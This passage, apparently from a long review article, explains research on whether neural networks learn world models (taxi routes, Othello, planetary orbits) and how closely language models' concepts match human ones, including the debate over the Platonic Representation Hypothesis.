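Compression is a strict test. If each continuation has 50 turns, a pair of routes must pass 1,500 checks, and a model that randomly failed one check in 2,000 would fail more than half of the pairs. A model could therefore score 0.50 even if it treated the two routes alike nearly all the time. Scores also depend on the threshold. With a threshold of one in ten thousand, the random-walk model scored 0.79 on compression and at least 0.97 on both distinction measures. With one in a million, compression rose to 0.99,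 but distinction recall fell to 0.11 because the model then accepted too many continuations.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that each model's routes implied. An algorithm built the map from 6,400 generated routes, using real streets wherever it could. When a route made an illegal turn, the algorithm added the false street, up to half a mile long, that let the route continue furthest. The random-walk model's map had streets that ran in a different direction from their labels and others that would have needed flyovers. For comparison, the researchers drew a map from correct routes with random mistakes inserted at the model's error rate. This map looked much more like Manhattan, so the model's mistakes were not just random.

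In a practical test, the researchers forced detours by randomly replacing some of the model's chosen turns with other legal ones as it produced a route. When each turn had a 1% chance of being replaced, the shortest-path model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 69%. An average route in that data has about 39 turns, so only about a third of the routes would have included a detour. By this rough calculation, nearly all of those must have failed. With a 50% chance of a detour at each turn, none of the shortest-path model's routes were valid. The random-walk model's share was still 97% at that rate and 74% at a 75% chance.

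Random walks probably make better training data because they use streets in all sorts of circumstances, including many in which the taxi is going the wrong way. Shortest-path routes never show a taxi leaving the best route, so they contain no examples of how to recover. Model size can't be the main reason for the difference. The random-walk model had 1.5 billion weights and the shortest-path model had 89 million, but the model trained on routes with simulated traffic was as large as the random-walk model and did about as badly as the small one. The amount of data may have played some part, since the random-walk model was trained on about 40 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model and about three times as much data as the simulated-traffic model.

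These scores are also a flawed measure of the shortest-path models. The tests start from random routes, which these models have never seen, and distinction recall counts every legal turn as one the model should accept. A perfect predictor of shortest routes would give almost no probability to a legal turn that leads away from the destination, so it would score lower. The low scores partly reflect a difference between what the researchers wanted the models to learn and what the models needed to learn to predict their training data. The detour failures are harder to explain this way, because there the models only had to keep to real streets.

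The same pattern appeared in Othello. Vafa and colleagues tested two of Li's networks, one trained on championship games and one on synthetic games. The synthetic-game network scored 0.98 on compression and at least 0.99 on both distinction measures, and nearly all its games remained legal whichever moves the researchers forced on it. The championship network scored 0.00 on compression, and only 5% of its games remained legal when the researchers replaced 10% of its moves at random. Champions avoid most bad moves, so their games cover a narrow part of what the rules allow.

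### The map inside the random-walk model

A map reconstructed from a model's routes can look strange even if the model's internal map is accurate, because a model that loses track of its position may attempt impossible turns. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internals of the random-walk model to find out whether its map was wrong or it had lost track of its position.

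They found an accurate map in the model's activations. For each intersection, they averaged the activations over many visits and subtracted the overall average, which gave a direction in activation space for that intersection. For 99.6% of intersections, comparing new activations with these averages identified the intersection correctly at least nine times in ten. To test whether the model used the directions, they chose two intersections that were one move from the same destination but required different turns. With the taxi at one intersection, they subtracted that intersection's direction from the activations and added the other's. In 93% of 200 trials, the model chose the turn that would have been right from the other intersection. It never did so without the edit, and adding directions for random intersections produced that turn 8% of the time.

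The model's activations also encoded the streets. A linear probe could tell from the activations where a given turn would lead 89% of the time, even at intersections left out of the probe's training. A separate part of the activations encoded the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, over 99% of the turns were still legal, but for distant destinations the share of rides that arrived fell from 94% to 23%.

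The errors arose because the model packs directions for about 4,500 intersections mostly into a space of 244 dimensions, so they overlap. The overlap normally causes no errors because the signal for the true position is strong enough, but that signal weakens when the taxi has already made 60 or more turns and is still at least 20 turns from its destination. A wrong intersection could then become the most active one, and the model would choose a turn that was legal there but not at the taxi's real position. These situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test that produced the strange map, and they accounted for more than half of the rides that went off the map.

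A model can also get a low compression score while correctly representing where both routes end. Beckmann and colleagues inspected 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test. In every pair, the activations at the end of both routes encoded the correct shared intersection, and the failures arose in the continuations. When they kept the same routes but moved the destination from within 4 moves to more than 60 moves away, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

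The random-walk model seems to have roughly the map people expected but to use it unreliably in unfamiliar situations. Some of the failure remains unexplained, because artificially strengthening the correct position at every step raised compression only from 0.52 to 0.69.

The same method reliably identified far fewer intersections in the models trained on shortest paths, only 13% in one and 17% in the other. Yet Vafa and colleagues' probes had read the current intersection from these models more than 90% of the time. How much of a map such a model appears to have depends a good deal on the method of measurement and on which rides the researchers use.

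A network that reliably finds the shortest route may not use a familiar method, such as the textbook one of searching outward from the starting point. *Spectral Journey* (2025) examined two-layer networks that had learned to find shortest paths in small graphs. The networks' representations of the connections closely matched a set of coordinates that mathematicians compute from the whole graph. *Spectral Journey* proposes that the networks use these coordinates to find paths, with an algorithm that was new to the researchers.

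### Learning a new task from a few examples

People mostly use pretrained models for tasks other than the one the models were trained on, so Vafa and colleagues (2025) ask what a model carries over to a new task. A physicist who knows Newton's laws will generalise from a few observations in a way that is consistent with them. If a model has learned the structure of its world, its generalisations should likewise be consistent with that structure. The researchers call their test an inductive bias probe, since inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations to others. Unlike the probes described so far, it does not use the model's activations.

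For a world with a finite number of states, the test begins by giving each state a label of 0 or 1 at random. The researchers fine-tune the model on 100 sequences with their labels, then look at its predictions for other sequences. They repeat this with 100 different sets of labels. Write φ(x) for the true state after sequence *x*, and m_D(x) for the model's prediction after fine-tuning on dataset *D*. The two scores are

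$$\text{R-IB} = \Pr\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)=\varphi(x')\big)$$

$$\text{D-IB} = 1-\Pr\big(m_D(x)=m_D(x') \mid \varphi(x)\neq\varphi(x')\big)$$

R-IB measures how often sequences that lead to the same state get the same prediction, and D-IB measures how often sequences that lead to different states get different predictions. A model that always answered 1 would score perfectly on R-IB and fail on D-IB. Because two different states share a random label half the time, the researchers rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

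The tests used Othello and a much simpler world, a line of five positions where a walker steps left, steps right or stays put. The networks included transformers and LSTMs, an older recurrent design.

| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, not pretrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, pretrained | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
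| LSTM, pretrained | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |

The pretrained networks' top predictions were legal every time on the five-position line and more than 99% of the time in Othello. But on the line, the transformer often gave different answers to sequences that had brought the walker to the same position. In Othello, pretraining didn't improve the transformer's scores.

Other results in the same paper make the Othello scores look less bad. When the researchers trained the networks to judge whether black or white had more discs on the board, pretraining raised the transformer's accuracy from 75% to 96%, so it had clearly learned something useful about the board. Random labels are also an odd basis for generalisation. Even a network with a perfect record of all 64 squares would tend to give similar boards similar answers, which lowers D-IB. That doesn't explain the middling R-IB, though, since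 two sequences of moves that lead to the same board should get the same answer.

When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned pretrained networks to output the whole board, the boards often had mistakes, but even the wrong ones often had exactly the right set of legal moves. In the labelling test, the transformer was worse at distinguishing sequences that led to different boards when those boards had the same legal moves (0.46) than when their legal moves differed (0.63). Both results show the networks merging boards that have the same legal moves, as the theory suggests.

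Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the taxi model, which had an accurate map but also represented intersections with the same legal turns by similar directions. During training, the model learned which turns were legal before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. The grouping later limited the damage from errors, because when the model mistook one intersection for another, a turn that was legal at one was often legal at the other. A model that groups states by their legal moves may therefore still distinguish the states within each group.

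### Planetary orbits

The best-known experiment in the 2025 paper concerns physics. Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also accounts for much else:

$$F = G\,\frac{m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the masses of the two bodies, *r* is the distance between them and *G* is a constant. Vafa and colleagues asked whether a network that predicts orbits would arrive at anything like Newton's account.

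Researchers trained a transformer with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated solar systems. It predicted orbits in new solar systems extremely well, with an R² above 0.9999. They then fine-tuned it to predict the force on each planet. For our own solar system, they gave it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the rest poorly.

In a larger version, they fine-tuned the model on forces from thousands of simulated systems. They then used symbolic regression, a search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to express its predictions as a law. Five samples produced five different laws, all of them wrong. One was

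$$F \propto \cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$$

which doesn't depend on distance at all. A planet's mass hardly affects its own orbit, so nobody could work out the force from the orbit alone. The researchers allowed for this by including two true force values from each test orbit in the training data. They also gave the true masses, positions and velocities to a very simple predictor, which just looks up the two most similar known cases. From its predictions, the same search recovered Newton's law every time.

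Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it had a different law for each sample, but that may read too much into the formulas. If the predictions were just inaccurate, a search for a short formula would probably also return a different odd one each time. The comparison with the simple predictor shows that the search works on good predictions, but it doesn't show how the search behaves on bad ones. The safer conclusion is that the model had no representation of force that fine-tuning could readily use.

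### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, February 2026) traced this failure to the way the model received its data. Each of the 7,000 intervals had its own token, and each token began with a random vector, so at the start of training the vectors for neighbouring positions were no more alike than those for opposite ends of the solar system. The network had to learn from the data which intervals were next to each other, and it never fully did. The best linear match between the trained vectors and the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network can hardly compute a force that depends on distance if it doesn't represent distances reliably.

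In smaller experiments with simple waves, Liu and colleagues measured how this problem depends on the number of intervals *V* and the number of training tokens *D*:

$$1-R^2 \approx 0.52\,D^{-1.15}\,V^{1.33}$$

By this formula, doubling the number of intervals requires about 2.2 times as much data to compensate. A simpler remedy is to give the network the coordinates as plain numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried that and found it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that when a network builds an orbit step by step from its own outputs, small errors accumulate until the predicted planet falls into the sun or flies away. They added random noise to the earlier positions during training so that the network learned to handle imperfect inputs. With the right amount of noise, plain numbers gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of data they tried.

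The network still didn't learn Newtonian mechanics when its input included up to 100 past positions. Linear probes recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² of 0.998) but the force only roughly (about 0.9). When the researchers limited the input to the last two positions, the probes recovered the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

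A little algebra explains the reversal. If **r** is a planet's position, Δt the time between observations and **a** the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass, then to a good approximation

$$\mathbf{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\mathbf{r}_t - \mathbf{r}_{t-1} + \mathbf{a}(\mathbf{r}_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last term bends the path. To predict well, a network given only two positions has to compute the bend, and therefore the force, while a network given 100 can fit a curve instead. The researchers chose two positions because they already knew that two are enough to apply Newton's law, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would find the law without that help.

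The networks that saw more points also predicted better, because a fit to many points is less sensitive to noise. The better predictors therefore fitted ellipses, as in Kepler's account, rather than following Newton's. Whether this counts as divergence depends on what people expected, since an astronomer in 1610, decades before Newton's theory, would have been satisfied with a network that fitted ellipses.

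Liu and colleagues studied an easier problem than the original study did, with a single planet, a sun of fixed strength and one time step. They relied on linear probes and didn't repeat the test of learning from a few examples, so it is still unclear whether their network would apply what it learned about the force to new tasks. But they showed that much of the original failure came from particular design choices rather than from training on prediction itself.

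Other experiments also suggest that learning to predict well doesn't fully determine a model's internal structure, and that the model's design determines much of the rest. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) trained transformers and recurrent networks on walks across a small grid that had to end at a fixed place after 20 steps. Both reached the best possible loss. In the transformers, the walker's position and the time elapsed appeared clearly at an early stage, although predicting the next step required less information. The recurrent networks had no such separate stage. Among the taxi models, Beckmann and colleagues judge the training data to be the most important factor, but the objective mattered too. When they compared two small random-walk models, a linear probe correctly recovered where streets lead 82% of the time in the ordinary model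 and 95% of the time in one that had also learned to predict its own next internal state.

### Large language models

The networks described so far each learned one small world from scratch. Vafa and colleagues (2024) also tested general language models, using a puzzle about three people and three seats. Statements such as "A is in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements still possible. When the statements fixed everyone's seat, the models usually answered correctly. To test compression, the researchers wrote two different sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, and asked after each set whether each of five further statements was still possible. A model failed if its answers differed between the two sets.

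| Model | Puzzle accuracy | Compression precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 0.98 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Qwen 1.5 (110B) | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| GPT-4 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.56 |

GPT-4 solved every complete puzzle but passed the compression test only 21% of the time. One inconsistency is enough to fail the test. If GPT-4 had answered each question correctly 84% of the time, with random mistakes, it would have passed about 21% of the time. Such mistakes would show a weakness in handling partial information, but they wouldn't require a systematically wrong picture of the seats.

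These models date from 2023 and 2024, but the 2025 paper includes a small test of three later ones: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each received 450 positions of a planet, with the force given at 10 of them, and had to predict the force at the others. Most of the predictions were poor. But the prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces, so the experiment tested whether the models would recognise a law they could have stated if asked.

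Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found that models can represent a structure yet often fail to use it. They assigned unrelated words to the cells of a grid and showed open-weight models a long random walk from word to word. The models' representations of the words gradually took on the layout of the grid. The researchers then gave examples of a rule, such as pairing each word with the one two cells below it, and asked the models to apply it to a new case. On a 4-by-4 grid, the models were right only about 40% of the time. Some exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates, so they could often learn the rule itself. The best reasoning models they tested, which write out long chains of intermediate steps, had limited success.

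Training on the right data can also help a lot. *From Word to World* (2025) reports that open-source language models predicted the next state in two text-based worlds with 99% and 98% accuracy after fine-tuning on records of how each action changes a simulated environment.

These experiments don't establish a limit on what frontier models learn. The largest taxi model had 1.5 billion weights and was trained only on lists of turns. Frontier models are far larger, train on text that explains Newton's law, describes streets and sets out the rules of games, and can reason at length in writing before they answer. In 2026, such models proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades, which is hard to imagine without an accurate grasp of the structures involved. The small experiments show that a model can predict well even when its learned structure is missing or unreliable, but they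 can't show how often this happens in frontier models.

Puzzle scores have risen quickly too. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026), models from before late 2024 solved almost none of the logic puzzles, while Claude Opus 4.6 with extended reasoning solved 82 of 300. On the human-written puzzles in *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), GPT-6.1 Sol scored 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.1%. But these benchmarks measure correct answers, and GPT-4's perfect score on the seating puzzles shows that correct answers are weak evidence of consistency.

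*Latent Coherence* (October 2026) comes closer to the question. It tested whether seven frontier models obey the law of total probability. If a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance that a match goes ahead at 50% with rain and 90% without, it should put the overall chance of the match at 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.9, or 78%. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Some inconsistencies persisted, and longer reasoning did not reduce them. They occurred on particular questions, where the model's answer was also more likely to be wrong.

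## How closely do models' concepts match human ones?

Unlike Othello, ordinary concepts such as "flower" and "justice" have no rulebook. Researchers therefore judge how a model represents them by comparing it with people, who don't fully agree with one another.

Researchers have to compare human and model concepts indirectly, because a person's concept shows up only in ratings and choices, and no single number in a model's activations corresponds to any particular rating. But they can compare which things people and models treat as similar.

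### Comparing two distance tables

A standard method for this is representational similarity analysis. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, explain it with pasta, noodles and roses. Pasta and roses may both have a strong smell, but people find pasta more similar to noodles because it also looks and tastes like them. Suppose a person and a model rate these words and "thunder" from 0 to 5 for how strongly we taste, smell and hear each thing (the ratings are invented):

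| Word | Person (taste, smell, hearing) | Model (taste, smell, hearing) |
|---|---|---|
| pasta | 5, 3, 0 | 4, 2, 0 |
| noodles | 5, 2, 0 | 4, 1, 0 |
| rose | 0, 5, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| thunder | 0, 0, 5 | 0, 0, 3 |

The next step is to calculate the distance between every pair of words. For the person, pasta and rose are √((5 − 0)² + (3 − 5)² + (0 − 0)²) = 5.39 apart. This gives six distances for the person and six for the model, which we can rank from closest to furthest:

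| Pair | Person's distance | Rank | Model's distance | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pasta, noodles | 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 | 1 |
| pasta, rose | 5.39 | 2 | 4.12 | 4 |
| noodles, rose | 5.83 | 3 | 4.00 | 3 |
| rose, thunder | 7.07 | 4 | 3.16 | 2 |
| noodles, thunder | 7.35 | 5 | 5.10 | 5 |
| pasta, thunder | 7.68 | 6 | 5.39 | 6 |

The last step is to correlate the two rankings. If there are *n* pairs and *d* is the difference between a pair's two ranks, Spearman's rank correlation is

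$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 8}{6\times 35} \approx 0.77$$

A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. Here the model scores below 1 because it rates roses as having almost no smell, which puts "rose" closer to "thunder" than to either food. Its generally lower ratings don't affect the score, which depends only on the order of the distances. The method would work equally well if the model's list for each word had 4,000 numbers instead of three.

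A model can score high and still disagree with people a lot. Given a list of fifty foods and fifty noises, almost any model would place foods closer to each other than to noises, and noises closer to each other than to foods. That alone would give a correlation of about 0.75 with a person's distances, even if the model arranged the foods among themselves at random.

### Similarity between words

The choice of activations can matter more than the choice of model. *Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2025) compared three models from the open Pythia family, with 70 million, 1 billion and 12 billion weights, with people's similarity ratings for 1,000 pairs of words. Similarities calculated from the models' final-layer activations for single words never had a correlation above 0.25 with the human ratings.

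They then looked at individual neurons, the units whose outputs make up the activations. For each concept, they ran the model on 400 sentences that mentioned it and 1,000 written about other concepts, and picked out the neurons whose activity told the two sets apart. If A is the set of neurons for one concept and B the set for another, the similarity of the concepts is the share of neurons that they have in common:

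$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

If 100 neurons respond to "cat", 120 to "dog" and 60 of these to both, the similarity is 60/160, or 0.375. Measured this way, the correlations with human ratings were 0.70, 0.77 and 0.79 for the three models. People's ratings correlate with one another at 0.84. The 12-billion-weight model is therefore nearly as close to people as they are to each other by this measure, though it hardly resembles them by the other.

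The neurons probably do better partly because a word on its own can be ambiguous, while a sentence usually shows whether "apple" means the fruit or the company. But sentences can also inflate the match. The researchers point out that a text about cats may mention dogs too, so some neurons may count towards both concepts only because the two words often appear together.

The neurons also showed a hierarchy. Forty-two percent of the neurons shared by "dog", "cat", "horse" and "cheetah" were also neurons for "animal", compared with at most 8% in the baselines.

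Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, avoided ambiguous words by starting from descriptions. They gave Llama 3 (70B) example descriptions paired with the matching words, then a new description such as "Earth's natural satellite", and recorded the activations from which the model predicted "moon". With 24 examples in the prompt, the model produced the exact word 89% of the time.

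On a standard set of word pairs, the similarity between these activations correlated with human ratings at 0.78, compared with 0.46 for FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector. In an odd-one-out game with pictures of three objects, the activations correctly predicted people's choices 52% of the time, compared with 43% for FastText and 33% for guessing. The model had learned only by predicting text, while people had learned about these objects partly by seeing and handling them.

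The descriptions may have helped more than the comparison with FastText suggests. People wrote them, and good descriptions of a cat and a dog will both mention fur, claws and being a pet. So some of the human-like structure could have come from the prompt rather than from what the model had stored about these animals.

The distances also changed with the number of examples in the prompt. The model's distance table after one example correlated at 0.80 with its table after 120 examples, and the correlation rose to 0.97 after 24 examples. A model therefore doesn't have a single fixed distance table to compare with a human one, although the table becomes quite stable with enough context.

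### What later training does to the match

Most models in use have been fine-tuned, which might move their concepts closer to human ones or further away. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a model human-like. The researchers gave each of 77 open-weight models 35,000 questions, such as whether "banjo" or "car" is more similar to "lion".

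An algorithm used each model's answers to place 128 objects in a 30-dimensional map, with objects closer together the more often the model had judged them similar. The researchers then rotated, scaled and shifted this map to fit a human map built from 4.7 million choices by more than 12,000 people. A model's score was the share of the variation in the human map that its map explained.

Instruction tuning was the strongest predictor of a high score, and wider layers also predicted a higher one. In the few model families with published versions from each stage of training, the score rose after training on example responses and again after training on people's preferences. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics, had little effect. Together, all the factors explained 78% of the variation in scores between models, which is not a measure of how closely the models'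 maps matched the human map.

Fine-tuning may have changed the models' concepts less than these scores suggest. A model that has only been pretrained hasn't been taught to answer questions, so it might answer badly even if its activations arranged lions and banjos exactly as people do. The scores correlated with results on a test of how well models follow instructions (0.68). Studdiford and colleagues relied on answers because nobody knows which activations to compare across different kinds of model, and because people and models could then take much the same test. With this method, a better score can mean either more human-like concepts or better test-taking.

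FastText can't answer questions, so the researchers used its vectors directly. Its score was notably high, even though it is far smaller than any of the language models. Much of how people arrange common objects must be available from simple statistics about which words occur together.

### Categories and typical members

People sort things into categories and regard some members as better examples than others. For instance, they consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on both abilities, using data from classic psychology experiments of the 1970s that cover 1,049 items in 34 categories.

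To compare categories, the researchers took each item's activations from more than 40 open models and used k-means, a clustering algorithm, to sort the items into as many groups as there were human categories. They scored the match on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is identical groupings. The models averaged about 0.55 at their best layers. BERT-large, an early model with 340 million weights, scored 0.60, as good as or better than models 100 times its size.

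To test typicality, the researchers checked whether "robin" was closer to "bird" than "penguin" was in each model's representations. The correlation between this closeness and human typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models and 0.38 for BERT. It tended to be lowest in the layers that separated the categories best.

This is roughly what we would expect from how much each distinction reduces the loss. Whether a word names a bird or a piece of furniture affects the next token very often, while the difference between a typical bird and an odd one should matter much less often. The timing also fits, since in a model whose training history is public, most of the match with human categories appeared within the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps.

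Still, the typicality result may be partly due to the measure. The researchers compared a model's representation of each item with its representation of the category's name, and did not ask the models to rate typicality. A model could therefore have the information in a form that this comparison misses. Fedzechkina and colleagues got poor results from a similar comparison of single words.

The most striking claim in *From Tokens to Thoughts* is that models compress concepts more efficiently than people do. Shani and colleagues score a set of categories *C* for items *X* by

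$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c\in C}\sum_{i\in c}\lVert e_i-\bar e_c\rVert^2$$

The first term is the number of bits the categories preserve about which item is which. Sorting eight items into two groups of four preserves 1 bit, and putting each item in its own group preserves 3. The second term is the distortion, the average squared distance between an item's vector *e* and the centre of its group. The researchers set β to 1. A low total means few, compact groups, and the models' groups always had a lower total than the human categories.

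However, the comparison heavily favours the models. K-means minimises the distances to the group centres, which is what the second term measures. The human data are ratings without coordinates, so the distortion of a human category also has to be calculated from a model's vectors. Categories that people drew up for their own purposes would almost certainly look inefficient next to groups fitted to those vectors. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether models and people strike a different balance between compression and meaning.

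### Senses and movement

A model trained only on text has never smelled a flower or picked one. To test whether this makes models' concepts differ from ours, Xu, Peng and colleagues had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rate about 4,442 words that thousands of people had also rated. The models received closely matching instructions. Seven of the rating scales, such as how pleasant, exciting or concrete a word is, didn't refer to a particular sense or movement. Six covered the senses, including touch and sensations inside the body, and five covered movement, such as how much we experience something through actions of the hand or the torso.

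The benchmark was how well one person's ratings agree with another's. The researchers counted the cases in which they found no evidence that a model agreed with people less well than people agree with each other:

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Not about senses or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
| Senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Movement | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

In the researchers' representational similarity analysis, both the GPT and the Google models match people best on the non-sensory scales, where the body is least involved. But neither family shows the steady decline the researchers describe, from non-sensory scales to sensory ones and then to movement. For the two GPT models, the average correlation with people was only about 0.02 lower for the senses than for the non-sensory scales, but about 0.21 lower for movement. For the two Google models, it was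 already about 0.23 lower for the senses, and movement was no worse than the senses.

The benchmark is also easier to pass than it sounds. Averaging many people's ratings cancels out their individual quirks, so a model that predicts the average will usually agree with a given person better than another person would. On several of the non-sensory scales, GPT-4 did agree with people better than they agreed with each other. For at least one scale, the instructions were also to rate how exciting "human beings think" each word is. A model might predict those ratings accurately without organising its own representations the way people do. But the low scores for smell and movement are harder to dismiss, because the models couldn't even predict what people would say.

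Training on images may help models match human concepts. GPT-4 and Gemini, which were trained on both images and text, matched people better than their text-only predecessors, especially on scales closely related to vision. A scale's connection to vision explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, but only 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM. But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides training on images. Studdiford and colleagues found no overall benefit from training on images, and a slightly worse match after controlling for other differences, although their sample included few models trained on images. The four models in the word-rating study are also several generations old.

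### Concepts inside a chess model

Chess players have names for many strategic ideas, such as the knight outpost, a strong square from which enemy pawns can't drive the knight away. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues looked for six such concepts in a transformer with 270 million weights that plays at grandmaster level. It isn't a language model, but it has a similar architecture and reads the position as a line of text.

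The researchers trained probes to tell positions that illustrate a concept from positions that don't. In early layers, their best probes were up to 85% accurate. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy had fallen to between 50% and 65%, when guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the network starts with human-like concepts and shifts towards "alien" ones as it computes its move.

That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The early layers are close to the board itself, so a probe may be able to recognise an outpost from the positions of the pieces even if the network has no such concept. The researchers report no control for this, such as running the same probe on an untrained network. The last layers have to produce a move, and once the network has computed one, it can drop the information that led to it. Accuracy might therefore fall in the later layers whether or not the network had used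 the human concept.

Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places so that memorised openings are useless. Accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72%. They attribute this to the network's reliance on familiar patterns, and its play does get much worse in this variant. But the probes were trained only on standard positions, so the probes themselves may have failed to generalise. A better test would be to change the activations along a probe's direction and check whether the network's moves change, as researchers did with Othello.

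### Do stronger models become more alike?

If there were one best way to represent the world, good models might converge on it. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that as neural networks become more capable, their representations converge towards a shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, an image and its caption are two shadows of the same scene.

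Their evidence came from 1,024 images with captions. A vision model processed the images and a language model processed the captions. For each item, the researchers found the ten nearest images according to the vision model and the ten nearest captions according to the language model, and counted how many items appeared in both lists. For *m* items and *k* neighbours, the average overlap is

$$s=\frac{1}{mk}\sum_{i=1}^{m}|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|$$

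where N_A(i) and N_B(i) are the two lists for item *i*. The more capable the language model, the larger the overlap. Another measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), also rose. It compares the two complete tables of similarities, using their actual values rather than their ranks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) that scores like these can rise merely because the models are bigger. One cause is width. Two independent sets of random numbers, each with 4,096 numbers for each of 1,024 items, have a CKA of about 0.8 although they are unrelated. The effect is smaller for real activations because they vary along far fewer directions, but it tends to grow with the width of the model. The other cause is depth. Researchers usually report the highest score between any layer of one model and any layer of the other. Models with 24 and 32 layers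 have 768 such pairs, and comparing more pairs raises the highest score expected by chance.

The remedy is to find out what luck can achieve. In the example with pasta and thunder, there are 24 ways to assign the model's four sets of ratings to the four words. Two of them reach a correlation of 0.77, the correct one and the one that swaps pasta with noodles, so 0.77 is weak evidence with so few words. Gröger and colleagues likewise shuffled the pairing of images and captions many times and recalculated the best score each time. They took as a threshold τ the level that only 5% of shuffles exceed, and rescaled the real score:

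$$s_{\text{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s_{\text{obs}}-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

The correction turns a raw score of 0.40 with a threshold of 0.25 into 0.20. Across 204 pairs of models, it cut the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the overlap of neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues concluded that models converge only locally, on which things are close to each other, and named this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

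Two replies followed in the autumn of 2026. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that the two measures differ in more than one way. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances, the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common. A minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items. This share also rose with capability after correction.

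They then gave less credit for a shared link the more its length differed between the models, and increased this penalty in steps. At a middle setting, a 10% difference in length cut the credit for a link to 39%, and the total score fell to 35% of its original value. At the next setting, a 10% difference left almost no credit, and the score fell to about 5%. Neighbour overlap fell similarly. More importantly, the rise with capability also flattened out. You et al. conclude that models converge on which things are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart they are.

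Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, dispute both conclusions. A minimum spanning tree always links each item to its nearest neighbour, and about 88% of the links that the models' trees shared were of this kind. Comparing the trees was supposed to measure global structure, but it therefore mostly repeats the local measure.

They object to the correction used by Gröger and colleagues. When researchers take the best score over all pairs of layers, the correction's threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, and that threshold can rise faster with model size than the real match does. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned a rising trend in CKA (a correlation of 0.68 with model size) into a falling one (−0.85). In the Pythia family, it hardly changed the trend (0.93 to 0.89). When they compared fixed layers, the correction didn't reverse the trend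 in any of the four families they tested. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

Some of their other results are hard for anyone to use as evidence, because the trend depended on how the researchers prepared the activations. At middle layers of the BLOOMZ models, neighbour overlap and CKA both rose with model size under the preparation Huh and colleagues had used, but fell steeply under a simpler and equally reasonable one.

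The overlap also depends on the number of items compared. In sets of 256 images, vision and language models typically agreed on about 9% of an image's ten nearest neighbours, but in sets of 16,384 they agreed on fewer than 1%. With a few hundred images, the nearest neighbours of a dog might be other animals. With many thousands, they would be other dogs in similar poses, and captions seldom contain enough detail to pick out the same ones. The agreement still exceeds chance, which falls even faster, from about 4% to 0.06%, so the models do share some structure. But that structure is fairly coarse, and the claim that larger models share more of it depends on unsettled choices about how to measure it.

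### Agreement among models and agreement with people

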